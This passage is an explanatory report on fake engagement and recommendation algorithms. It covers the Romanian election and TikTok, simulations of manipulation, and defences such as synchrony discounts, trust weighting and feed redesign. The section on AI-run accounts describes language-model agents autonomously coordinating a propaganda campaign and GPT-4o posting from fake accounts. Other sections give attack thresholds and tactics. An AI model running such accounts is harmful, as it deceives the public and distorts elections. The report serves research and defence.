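Much of the public account of the campaign comes from intelligence files that the Romanian authorities declassified in the week of the annulment ruling. The files suggest that a pro-Russian campaign used the messaging app Telegram to recruit thousands of TikTok users to promote Georgescu, according to ABC News' *The EU makes an urgent TikTok inquiry on Russia's role*. It is unclear from the files whether he knew. If the account is right, many of the people promoting him were real users acting on instructions, so their engagement was coordinated but did not come from bots.

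*The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, summarizes reports by journalists and the intelligence services of a network of accounts that produced fake engagement and triggered TikTok's search suggestions. According to these reports, at least one undisclosed campaign paid small influencers to describe an ideal candidate without naming him, and people used the gifts that viewers can send during livestreams to promote political content. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. It describes the engagement as artificial at first and organic later, which would fit the music experiment in which a false lead became a real one for most songs.

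TikTok confirmed part of this in a 2025 report, which disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that worked through a seller of fake engagement and posted comments on a large scale to promote Georgescu and AUR, a nationalist party. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates the network's activity to December 2024. That is after the first round, but it may be when TikTok acted rather than when the comments began. TikTok also said it had removed six covert networks in 2024 that were aimed at Romanians.

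The network's size is weak evidence that a state paid for it, since StratCom's researchers got reactions from 30,011 accounts for a few hundred euros. Russia's role is still disputed. *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (Ernst, 2026) reports that the US House Judiciary Committee, relying on evidence from TikTok, concluded in February 2026 that the European Commission had interfered in the election and that Russia had not. Neither TikTok nor the committee is neutral. TikTok is under investigation in the same affair, and the committee published its conclusion in a report that accuses Europe of a ten-year censorship campaign.

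The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 over its handling of political advertising and the way its algorithm selects content (The Brussels Times' *EU investigates TikTok following suspicions of interference in Romanian elections*). Almost two years later, the Commission had still not reached a decision. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, urged it to publish its results (Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026)). On 8 October a spokesman said the Commission was still asking TikTok for a large amount of evidence, and that the company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026)).

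On 6 November EU regulators accused TikTok of breaking the bloc's rules on online content, but the charge concerns the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommendations, not the Romanian vote (Sîrbu (2026), in *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure"*).

In August 2026 Romania's High Court allowed the trial of Călin Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to begin (Dumitrescu 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors accuse them of actions against the constitutional order, and the Romanian press calls it the attempted-coup case. Hearings continued in September and November. A separate fraud case against Georgescu, over money that a businessman paid for an alleged bank guarantee, reached the courts in November (Veridica, *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*). A conviction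 in either case would not show that fake engagement won him votes.

We can be fairly confident that somebody bought fake engagement for Georgescu, because TikTok says so and had little reason to invent it. So far there are only allegations about who directed the campaign. None of the published findings separates the views that came from fake or paid activity from those that came from people who simply liked his videos.

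### Accounts that AI runs

Ordinary bots follow a script, for example by reposting everything from a given account, and the repetition makes them easier to catch. Accounts run by language models can write a different comment each time, and they may not need instructions on how to work together.

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes a simulation in which University of Southern California researchers filled an imitation of X with 50 AI agents, and later with 500. In the smaller version, ten agents had the goal of promoting a fictitious candidate and the other forty played ordinary users. Once the ten knew who their teammates were, they reposted each other's messages, settled on the same talking points and reused whatever had worked. They coordinated almost as well as agents that held strategy sessions and voted on a plan.

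The forty ordinary users were also AI agents, so the simulation doesn't show whether such a campaign would persuade real people. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stresses that it was only a simulation but says automated campaigns like this are already technically possible.

StratCom's researchers tested a simpler form of automation on real platforms by connecting the language model GPT-4o and an image generator to a commercial posting service. After the initial set-up, the system wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them from fake accounts without further help. The researchers estimate that an operator could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos for €10. Operators can therefore make and publish content with little difficulty but still find it hard to get people to see it, which makes the ranking a more important target.

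There is also evidence of fake accounts in real use, though it is weaker than the headlines suggest. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the flight of Russian drones into Polish airspace in September 2025. It classed 22% of them as fake. These profiles shifted blame away from Russia and attacked Poland's leaders, and many used AI-generated pictures and text. According to Cyabra, newer fake accounts spend less time promoting each other and instead comment under posts by journalists and influencers, who already have an audience. But Cyabra's detection method is proprietary, its own analysts checked the results, and it has a commercial interest in the threat seeming serious.

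Some people use AI for the same reason as the group in Kosovo, to make money from political emotion. The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es (2026) tracked 550 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated videos of supposed political protests. Their 5,800 videos, linked to 18 countries, had drawn more than 89 million views, or about 15,000 per video. The owners earned money from TikTok's payments to creators or put the accounts up for sale once they had enough followers. A buyer with political aims would get an audience that had never chosen to follow that buyer. The use of AI to make the videos doesn't mean that AI ran the accounts.

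The same ambiguity affects official totals. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and linked 147 of them to AI, far more than the year before (Odessa Journal's *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe*). A case could count as using AI whether an operator used it to translate a caption or a language model ran a hundred accounts. None of this evidence shows a real campaign in which agents coordinated without human direction, as they did in the simulation.

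That may be partly because such a campaign would be hard to recognise. The Southern California researchers suggest looking at how accounts behave together, such as whether they quickly reinforce each other despite having no obvious connection. Luceri adds that platforms may hesitate to search thoroughly, since removing bots would reduce the number of active users they can report. If AI-run accounts do escape detection more often, future counts based on the networks platforms catch will miss more of the total than Meta's did.

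### How much of the reach came from the ranking?

Facebook's own staff made the strongest claim that a platform's recommendations spread this kind of material. According to internal findings published by MIT Technology Review, by late 2019 troll farms in Eastern Europe, organised groups that post under false identities, ran all 15 of the most popular Facebook pages aimed at Christian Americans. They also ran ten of the top 15 pages aimed at Black Americans and four of the top 12 aimed at Native Americans. Altogether, troll-farm pages reached 140 million Americans a month. *Extended book excerpt* (glinden, 2023) quotes the company's data scientists, who wrote that users had not chosen the troll farms' content and that Facebook was "choosing to give them an enormous reach".

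These findings are dated. The 140 million is a monthly figure for pages that troll farms ran, while Appel and colleagues counted people who saw posts from networks that Meta had removed and judged to be engaged in US politics. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them doesn't mean that the problem had shrunk to a quarter of its size by 2020. The data scientists had good access to the recommendation system, but the published figures include no baseline, so they don't show how much of this reach the ranking added.

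Appel and colleagues tried to fill this gap using the participants in the 2020 experiments. People with a chronological feed or without reshares saw less content from deceptive networks, but they also used Facebook less. Someone who sees a fifth fewer posts will see about a fifth fewer from fake accounts, even if the ranking treats those accounts like any others. To find an effect beyond that of reduced use, the researchers needed to know whether network content made up a smaller share of what people saw, but too few participants had seen any of it to tell.

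No public study has isolated the ranking's contribution. StratCom measured forged reactions but not how many real people saw the posts as a result, and Appel and colleagues measured how many people saw the networks' posts but not how many of those views came from forged reactions. Researchers could connect the two with a fairly simple experiment in which they publish pairs of similar harmless posts, buy likes for one randomly chosen post in each pair, and compare how many real people see each. They would have to avoid buying views and get the platform's help to separate bots from people. The European Commission might not need an experiment for Romania, since its investigation covers how TikTok selects content and it can demand the company's records.

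## How does coordinated engagement enter the ranking, and can the ranking discount it?

The closest thing to such an experiment took place on Reddit, where users vote posts up or down and the votes influence which posts appear first. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a program that picked a new post every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. For each of the 93,019 posts, they recorded the score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

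On average, one extra upvote raised a post's final score by 11%, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. The upvote also made a post 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A few very popular posts strongly affect these averages, but the differences held when the researchers excluded the top 1% of posts. In a parallel experiment on comments, upvotes did not reliably raise the final score, while a downvote cut it by 37%. Fake votes may therefore work better for pushing down other people's comments than for promoting one's own.

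An early upvote moves a post up the page and shows readers that somebody liked it. As in the music experiment, the design can't separate these two effects. Either way, the platform counts the fake reaction as a sign of popularity and shows the post to more people. Their reactions are genuine, so the post can keep spreading after the platform deletes the fake accounts.

Some campaigns also exploit how a platform counts likes. Menczer and his colleagues have seen one account post a message, which other accounts under the same control then liked and unliked hundreds of times in a short period. The organisers later deleted the message to avoid detection. This trick should work only if the system treats every repeated like as new interest, so a platform could defeat it by counting no more than one like per account on each post.

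Fake popularity doesn't always last. On GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, users give stars to projects they like, and some project owners buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) reports that a 1% increase in fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, while a 1% increase in real stars went with 0.36% more the next month. After two months, projects with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones. The fake stars may not have caused this, since a short-sighted owner might both buy stars and neglect the project. The pattern is also less reassuring for social media, because most posts stop getting attention before a two-month boost would fade.

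### How much of the feed can forged reactions take?

Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, measure what a campaign gains among people who are not part of it. Their measure, the algorithmic penetration rate, is the share of places in ordinary users' recommendation lists that the promoted items occupy:

$$\text{APR} = \frac{\text{places filled by promoted items}}{\text{all places in ordinary users' lists}}$$

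They run each simulation with and without the campaign and subtract one rate from the other. The promoted items are present in both runs, so the difference comes from the forged activity and the reactions it causes.

The main version has 200 simulated people and 1,000 items, 40 of them promoted. In each of 30 rounds, the coordinated accounts interact with the promoted items, and the recommender then shows every ordinary user ten items. These users click, like, comment or share with probabilities that depend partly on their interests and the item's popularity. All of this activity feeds into the next round. The users' histories come from public data on news reading, film ratings and music listening, and the researchers added the promoted items.

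They compared three ways of choosing the ten items: at random, by popularity, and by a mixed score that combined popularity with freshness, quality, the user's interests and the behaviour of similar users. The table shows how many percentage points the campaign added to the promoted items' share of places.

| Data | Random | Popularity | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.0 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
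| Films (MovieLens) | 0.0 | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.0 | +47.0 | +39.4 |

Under random selection, reactions don't affect what people see, so forging them achieved nothing. Under popularity ranking on the music data, the campaign took almost half of all places. If all 200 people were ordinary users, they had a total of 60,000 places over the 30 rounds, so the 1,120 forged interactions gained about 28,000 places, or about 25 per interaction.

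That rate would not hold on a large platform. When Li and colleagues added users but kept the campaign the same size, its share of music recommendations fell. A real operator could buy more reactions, though. The researchers suggest that the gap between music and news arises because people return to the same artists, so popularity builds up, while news goes stale quickly, but they did not test this.

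The mixed score is the closest of the three to a modern feed, but it counts popularity directly, unlike X's weighted sum. Forged likes on X can therefore affect the ranking only through candidate selection and model training. *CoSimRec* shows that forged reactions can spread through such a loop, but its percentages are not estimates for any real platform.

### A threshold in one system and not in another

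Li and colleagues also tested LightGCN, a recommender that learns from a network linking users to the items they have liked. If two people liked the same films, the system can recommend other films that one of them liked to the other. A fake profile that likes only the promoted film has little connection to other users, so the researchers made each one like 20 popular films as well.

They promoted nine films, one at a time, with the proportion of fake profiles ranging from 5% to 30%. Up to 15%, the promoted film gained essentially nothing. At 20% the gains were tiny and uneven, and at 25% they jumped to about 3.5 percentage points, whether the film had been obscure or popular. A film can appear only once in a list, so if the lists held ten films, as in the main experiments, the promoted film was now in about a third of them. Fake profiles that left out the popular films produced almost no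 gain at any proportion.

A separate test on a smaller set of films shows why a rise in rank can be misleading. With 5% fake profiles, the promoted film climbed about 1,250 places but did not reach anyone's top 20. With 20%, the attack had a 97% success rate at getting the film into the top 20. The system's accuracy at predicting genuine users' preferences barely changed, so a company that monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

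Creating a quarter as many fake profiles as a platform has users would be impractical, but that threshold applies only to this model and this strategy. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) tests whether fans can promote a song by carefully choosing where to place it in their own playlists. The recommender is a transformer that suggests what should come next in a playlist. Placing the song in as few as 60 playlists got it recommended up to 25 times as often as expected from its frequency in the training data. In the published version, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data got their song recommended up to 40 times as often as similarly rare songs.

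Forty times a very small number may still be small, so these results don't mean that 60 people can take over a music service. But the fans used real playlists and deceived nobody about who they were, and recommendations of other songs hardly changed. The system learns from their organised effort just as it would from faked engagement, which makes it hard to block one without blocking the other.

### When people follow the fake accounts

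In some feeds, reactions count mainly when they come from accounts the user follows. A forger then has to win followers before the reactions are worth anything. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, study this situation with a simulation called SimSoM. It uses the real follower links among about 10,000 Twitter accounts, all of which had shared news, some of it from low-quality sources. Simulated users either write a new post or reshare one from their feed, which holds the 15 most recent posts. The chance of resharing post $m$ is

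$$P(m) \propto a_m \, e_m \, r_m$$

where $a_m$ is the post's appeal, $e_m$ is how often the user's friends have shared it and $r_m$ is its recency. Fake accounts can raise their influence by getting more people to follow them, by writing more appealing posts, or by flooding feeds with repeated posts that inflate $e_m$.

Truong and colleagues measured the average quality of posts in real users' feeds as a share of its level in a network without fake accounts. When each real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, quality fell to less than half. When the chance was 1%, quality fell to just under 70% if flooding gave fake posts 64 times the usual exposure, and to about 70% if every fake post was irresistible. All three tactics at full strength reduced quality to 30%. The researchers conclude that winning followers is the most damaging tactic.

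That conclusion depends on how far they took each tactic. The model grew out of one in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019). A later preprint of that paper sets the number of fake accounts at 5% of the real ones, or about 500. If users have a 10% chance of following each one, the average user follows 50 fake accounts alongside about 180 real ones, far more than most operators of fake accounts could hope for. At 1%, the user follows only five. Every fake post in the model has a quality of zero, and a real post's quality doesn't affect whether people share it, so a drop in quality to below 70% means that fake posts fill more than 30% of the feed. With flooding, fewer than 3% of the accounts people follow can supply nearly a third of what they see, so flooding may be the more effective tactic for an operator with few followers.

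Targeting influential users did less damage than picking followers at random. The influential users' feeds fill up with fake posts, which then compete with each other, while most other users see fewer of them. This comparison assumes that the operator wants to reach everyone. An operator trying to sway a particular group might be happy with that result.

SimSoM leaves out the platform's ranking, search and unfollowing, and treats all real users as alike, so it is more useful for comparing tactics than for predicting the damage. Lou and colleagues suggest that platforms warn people when they follow an account that posts low-quality material, or when an account they already follow changes its name or deletes many posts. Such warnings would help most where fake accounts depend on followers.

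### The same attack under five rankings

The way a ranking combines reactions can matter more than the number of fake reactions it receives. In *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*, a workshop paper from New York University and the University of Oxford, Mehta, State and colleagues (2022) simulated 2,500 Reddit users whose habits came from real posting histories. They tested five of Reddit's sort orders against similar amounts of brigading, in which a group organises to downvote other people's posts or comments.

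The "controversial" order, which favours posts with many upvotes and downvotes, led to many more views of disinformation over time. The "rising" order, which favours recent posts with many upvotes and comments, almost eliminated those views. One likely reason is that a downvote adds to a post's controversy, so a group trying to bury a post can end up promoting it.

These results are preliminary, and Mehta and colleagues give no effect sizes. They had not yet simulated a campaign that promotes its own posts with fake comments and upvotes. The "rising" order ranks posts higher for those reactions, so it might do badly in that test. In each run, everyone used the same sort order, while real Reddit users can choose.

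### Discounting reactions that arrive together

If a ranking must use reactions, it can give less weight to those that look coordinated. Timing is an obvious clue, since a seller with 60 accounts can make them all like a post within minutes.

Suppose a platform ranks posts by likes. One post has 5 genuine likes and 60 bought ones that arrived almost at once, and its rivals have between 20 and 40 likes each. With 65 likes, it ranks first. If the platform counts each synchronised like as a tenth of a like, the post's score drops to 5 + 6 = 11, below every rival. Now suppose a charity's post about a petition has 5 likes. The charity emails its members about it, and 60 of them like it in the same few minutes. That post's score also drops from 65 to 11, although all its likes are genuine.

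In *CoSimRec*, penalising synchronised activity reduced the promoted items' share in all six combinations of data and ranking tested. It had the largest average effect of the defences that did not use hidden labels. But the simulated campaign concentrated its activity in narrow time windows, the pattern the penalty targets, and the system detected synchrony without error. A real detector would miss some campaigns and penalise some innocent ones.

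A forger can respond to the discount by buying more likes. To overtake the rival with 40 likes, the post in the example needs 36 bought likes without the discount and 351 with it. At the quarter of a cent per reaction that StratCom's researchers paid, the cost rises from 9 cents to 88 cents. A cap would be harder to beat, because if the platform counted any burst as at most ten likes, the forged post could never score more than 15. But a petition with 100,000 supporters would also stop at 15 if they all responded at once.

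Spreading the likes over two days would avoid the discount altogether, but the likes would help the forger less, because a post loses freshness while it waits and an early lead is worth more than a late one. Sellers may already be slow enough to escape the discount. StratCom's suppliers could take days to deliver an order, so a rule that discounts only likes arriving within the same few minutes could miss many bought ones.

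Repeated overlap between accounts is a better sign of coordination than a single burst of activity. Menczer's group looks for accounts that post at the same times, share identical sets of links or hashtags, promote the same users or act in suspiciously similar sequences. It is easy to explain why sixty people like one petition, but harder to explain why the same sixty like forty unrelated posts in the same order. Even then, a fan club or a party's volunteers can look much like a bought network, because they often react to the same posts and may use the same prepared text.

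The platform also has to decide whether to discount the whole item or only the suspicious likes. *CoSimRec* subtracts its penalty from the whole item's score. If a real platform did this, someone could push an opponent's post down the ranking by buying it a burst of likes. Discounting only the suspicious likes avoids this problem, because each one still adds a little to the score and takes nothing away from the genuine ones.

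### Damping popularity, adding variety and penalising bad sources

A platform could instead reduce the influence of popularity without trying to identify forged reactions. This can't help when likes alone determine the order. If the platform used the square root of the number of likes, the forged post would score 8.1 and its strongest rival 6.3, so the forged post would still rank first.

Damping can change the ranking when the platform combines popularity with other information. Suppose the platform also scores how well each post suits the user, from 0 to 10, and gives the forged post 3 and the rival 6. If it adds this score to the number of likes, the forged post wins by 68 to 46. If it adds the score to the square root of the likes, the forged post loses by 11.1 to 12.3. Damping applies equally to posts that earned their popularity, and in the music experiment, popularity did carry some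 information about quality. In *CoSimRec*, the effect of damping varied greatly between settings.

Making lists more diverse can be good for readers, but it is a weak defence against forged popularity. In *CoSimRec*, reordering items for diversity frequently had no effect or even increased the promoted items' share. Reordering changed which other items competed for places but didn't lower the promoted items' scores. If an operator promotes posts on ten subjects, a rule that prefers a mix of subjects may give those posts more chances to appear.

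A penalty for items with similar meaning had the same weakness. It might catch a campaign that posts one message a thousand times, but an operator can now ask a language model for a thousand versions. Menczer wrote in 2024 that the best detectors of AI-generated text could not tell AI-run accounts from human ones in real use.

Penalising low-credibility items was the most effective defence in *CoSimRec*. Alone or combined with the other defences, it removed more than 98% of the promoted items' share in several settings with the mixed score. However, the simulation supplied the credibility information, drawing each item's risk value from one distribution for promoted items and another for the rest. No platform has comparable information about new posts. The result is an upper limit on what perfect information could achieve, and Li and colleagues present it that way.

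Real platforms have to use cruder information, such as a source's track record. This can work for familiar publishers, as Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 suggest, but most posts don't link to a rated source. A credibility penalty also wouldn't discount bought likes on a true post.

### Giving trusted accounts more weight

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* proposes that GitHub give more weight to stars from active or authentic users, or from programmers who use the project. The site could also silently ignore stars from suspicious accounts. A social network could similarly weight each account's engagement by the account's age, past behaviour or links to trusted accounts.

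The table shows the earlier post with five ordinary likes after 60 more are added from different groups. One rule counts each synchronised like as a tenth of a like, and the other counts each like from a new account the same way.

| Source of the other 60 likes | Plain count | Discount for synchrony | Discount for new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, new accounts, all at once | 65 | 11 | 11 |
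| Bought, new accounts, over two days | 65 | 65 | 11 |
| Bought, old accounts, all at once | 65 | 11 | 65 |
| Petition, long-standing users, all at once | 65 | 11 | 65 |
| Petition, people who have just joined, all at once | 65 | 11 | 11 |

Discounting likes from new accounts protects the charity's long-standing supporters and catches bought likes that arrive slowly. But it fails when the forger uses old accounts. Both rules then give the forger's likes the same score as those of the charity's established members, because the rules use only timing and account age, and the two groups match on both.

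Fake engagement can come from old accounts. On GitHub, accounts involved in fake-star campaigns stayed active for about as long as ordinary users who gave stars. Their behaviour was more revealing, since 78% did almost nothing except give stars. But another 15% also uploaded code and created projects, and the researchers could not always tell whether they were real people. A trust score that rewards a normal-looking history gives sellers a reason to fake one. Faking a history takes time, which raises the price of fake engagement, but AI can produce much of the activity cheaply.

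Activities that are harder to fake are better evidence of genuine engagement. Accounts in the GitHub campaigns, for example, rarely reported bugs or contributed changes to other people's projects. Social media has fewer such activities. Approval from people who usually disagree with each other may be one, although forgers could try to fake that too.

Trust weighting would also disadvantage some honest users even if there were no forgers, because everyone starts with a new account. If newcomers' reactions barely count, established users decide what becomes popular, and a community that joins a platform late has little influence on what others see. The same applies to people who open an account after an event that affects them, such as a flood or a factory closure. Someone who mostly reads and seldom posts could also look less trustworthy than a well-run bot. A platform can reduce the disadvantage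 to newcomers by letting trust grow quickly at first, but forged accounts would benefit too.

### Looking for distorted totals

The system in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) first checks whether a batch of ratings looks unusual for the product, without using the identities of the accounts that gave them. It looks up those accounts only after it has fixed that judgement. Most detectors instead start by looking for accounts that behave suspiciously.

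For each batch, the system calculates how far one would have to move the ratings, on average, to turn them into the product's usual pattern. If six of 30 ratings would each have to move three stars, the distance is 6 × 3 ÷ 30 = 0.6. Even honest batches differ somewhat from the usual pattern by chance, so the system subtracts the distance it would expect from chance alone. The remainder, $d_t$, is the evidence from batch $t$, and it can be positive or negative. An account's score is

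$$S_u = \sum_t a_{u,t}\, d_t$$

where $a_{u,t}$ is the number of ratings that account $u$ gave in that batch. One unusual batch says little about anybody in it. An account that keeps turning up in unusual batches builds up a high score, while one that is merely active should have positive and negative values that partly cancel out.

Guo and colleagues tested this on old Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In each selected batch of 30 ratings, they changed six to five stars and assigned those six to invented accounts. When each invented account was used once, a randomly chosen manipulating account scored higher than a randomly chosen comparison account 50% of the time, which is chance. When each was used 16 times, the figure was 80%. In a stricter test, each manipulating account had a twin that took part in the same batches with the original ratings left in place. The manipulating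 account scored higher 74% of the time.

The method can find distortions that leave the average rating unchanged. When the researchers made ratings more extreme in both directions without changing a batch's average, the method ranked the manipulating accounts correctly 91% of the time. It also complements searching for accounts that act together. In a test that mixed altered ratings with teams that repeatedly rated the same products, searching only for teams scored 75%, and combining the two methods scored 87%.

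Ordinary change over time is a serious problem for detection, though. The average evidence was 0.104 in later batches that the researchers had not altered, and their manipulation added only 0.076. Honest shifts in opinion can therefore look as suspicious as an attack. An attack can also make a batch look more normal. On one set of products, changing three ratings per batch moved the ratings back towards their earlier pattern, and the manipulating accounts scored higher than the others only 18% of the time.

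The score was also a poor way to search all of the about 1.7 million accounts. To find half of the planted accounts, an investigator would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts when ranking them by score, but only 907 when ranking them by number of reviews. Counting reviews worked better partly because each planted account had written eight, which is unusual on Amazon. Among accounts with exactly eight reviews, the typical planted account scored higher than about 93% of the others.

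To use this method on a feed, a platform would need a substitute for star ratings, perhaps the usual mix of likes, replies and reports, or the usual pattern of reactions over the first hours. New posts and new subjects have no history to compare with. The method can't identify a forger who uses each account only once, which is affordable at the low prices StratCom found. It would also flag the charity's petition, because its likes follow an unusual pattern. Guo and colleagues advise against automatic punishment and intend the scores to help investigators decide where to look.

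### Slowing a post down instead of burying it

Even a fairly accurate detector will flag many innocent people if most bursts of activity are genuine. Suppose a platform sees 1,000 bursts a day, of which 50 are forged. A detector that catches 90% of the forged bursts and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would flag 45 forged bursts and about 48 genuine ones. If the platform hid the post behind each flagged burst, more than half of the hidden posts would be legitimate.

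For this reason, Li and colleagues argue that platforms should respond to signs of coordination with graded friction, an audit or a search for further evidence, and should not suppress posts automatically. They note that civic campaigns, fans and people responding to emergencies also coordinate. They add that tests of a detector should cover appeals and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some communities than on others. For instance, a detector trained on English-language spam might do badly on posts from a protest movement in another language.

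The platform could add friction by leaving the suspicious likes out of the count for a few hours while it shows the post to several hundred users, chosen without regard to those likes, and sees how they respond. If 500 people see each post and 25 like the petition while two like the forged post, the platform has good reason to count the petition's suspicious likes and ignore the forged post's. This works because the forger doesn't choose who is in the sample. If one operator's fake accounts make up 1% of all accounts, about five of the 500 will be the operator's.

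The sample has to suit the post. A petition to save a hospital in Leeds may matter a great deal to people nearby and bore everyone else, so a nationwide sample would make its support look forged. Sampling people in the area would be fairer, but it would also make it easier for an operator to get fake accounts into the sample. Each test also fills some space in people's feeds with posts they may not want.

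Menczer suggests a stronger check, in which a platform could require creators to prove that their content is accurate, or where it came from, before it reaches many people. He thinks this protects speech, because the right to speak doesn't include a right to exposure, and large numbers of fake posts make real voices harder to hear. But proving accuracy would be hard for someone filming a protest, and proving origin could expose a source who needs to stay anonymous. A platform could limit the burden by asking for proof only when it already has evidence of forged reactions.

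Delay can also do damage. A petition about tomorrow's vote may be useless the day after, and a platform can't spend several hours testing a flood warning before spreading it. A platform could exempt emergency services in advance, but residents are often the first to report a flood, and their warning may look like coordinated engagement, with a sudden burst of shares from new or rarely used accounts.

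## What happens when the ranking rewards something other than predicted reactions?

Catching fake accounts and slowing down suspicious posts would not stop ragebait, because the ranking would still reward replies from real people. Several research teams have therefore changed what the ranking rewards by demoting certain posts and authors, combining reactions in a new way, or adjusting for how many people have seen a post. Some platforms also use surveys and judgements about sources.

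### Turning down toxic politics and frequent posters

Most researchers have to work around an algorithm they don't control, but Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, lets anyone write a feed and offer it to users. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues wrote three feeds and randomly assigned one to each of 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans. The experiment ran for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, and 1,475 people completed it.

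One feed was reverse-chronological. Another, based on engagement, took the most popular posts of the past day and week and showed each user those most similar to posts they had engaged with before. The researchers' alternative, "diversified extremity", also favoured posts that the user was likely to engage with, but it adjusted the scores of posts about politics and social issues. Among these, it raised the scores of posts that were probably constructive and lowered the scores of posts that were probably toxic or came from anyone who had already posted five times that day.

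Perspective, a Google tool, estimated how toxic and how constructive each post was. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In a pilot, the researchers combined its estimates with the number of likes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{0.965\,P(\text{toxic}) + 1.02\,P(\text{constructive})}{P(\text{toxic}) + P(\text{constructive})} \times \ln(\text{likes})$$

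The most toxic posts kept 96.5% of their score, and the most constructive got 102% of theirs. Because the formula uses the logarithm of likes, these small adjustments would let a constructive post with about 690 likes rank level with a toxic one with 1,000.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, before the election the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after the election it contained nearly 80% more. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the 80% figure probably refers to outrage. Posts from outside users' networks were the bigger source of toxicity. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from within users'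 networks.

The diversified feed contained less outrage and less toxic and political content than the engagement feed. Northwestern's researchers wanted a feed that better represented the whole conversation on Bluesky, but the plain chronological feed did this best. That may partly reflect how they built the chronological feed, which the study's supplement describes as a sample of posts from across Bluesky. The audits of X used feeds of followed accounts as their baseline, so the percentages from the two platforms are not comparable.

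The diversified feed also showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, even though it gave them a bonus. About a tenth of the posts that Perspective classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, and the engagement feed promoted those. Very frequent posters wrote more constructive posts than other people did, as well as more toxic ones, so demoting them removed some well-reasoned commentary along with the abuse.

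### What people thought others would accept

Participants in the trial with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts than those with the chronological feed, but before the election they overestimated the share of such posts on Bluesky by slightly less. Only about 6% of posts were toxic. Participants with the chronological feed put the share about 33 percentage points too high, and the engagement group's estimates were nearly four points lower. Brady and colleagues describe a similar drop on a combined measure as a loss of accuracy. But the measure is the estimate minus the true share, so for people who guess too high, a lower score is better.

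The engagement feed did distort people's sense of what others would tolerate. Its users estimated that other people found toxic political posts about five points less acceptable, on a 100-point scale, than users of the chronological feed estimated. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated how acceptable such posts were. A quotation in Northwestern's press release states the opposite, but the survey data match Kellogg Insight's account. William Brady, who led the study, suggests that toxic posts usually come with angry responses, so readers conclude that their network disapproves.

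Before the election, the diversified feed reversed more than three of those five points. After the election, the difference was similar but no longer statistically significant. Accuracy and civility may conflict here, since people who think others disapprove of abuse might post less of it. The engagement feed's other effect on perceptions was clearly worse, because its users overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party.

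After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. None of the feeds significantly changed how much people posted, liked or shared. Brady sees this as evidence that platforms can cut divisive content without losing users. But participants had agreed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the trial couldn't show whether people would gradually stop using a feed they found dull.

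Hardly anyone in the study reacted to toxic posts. If the same is true elsewhere, a small group of very active users supplies many of the reactions that push such posts into other people's feeds. A platform would then have a reason to limit that group's influence, even if the platform's average user never argues with anyone.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Chronological order, which targets no particular kind of post, had no measurable effect on affective polarization in the Meta experiments. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted a narrow category of posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension for the study that reordered their For You feeds as they loaded. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

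The researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to check each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence, and rejection of facts that favour the other side. They treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before they changed anything, such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down. The number of places a post dropped was its position in the feed times the number of attitudes it expressed, times ten. A post in third place that expressed five attitudes dropped 150 places, which is more than the 94 posts the median participant saw in a day. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added about one hostile post for every 30 in the feed, taken from posts X had recommended to other participants with the same politics. Both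 changes lasted a week, and each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

The table shows the differences from the control groups. Feelings are on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
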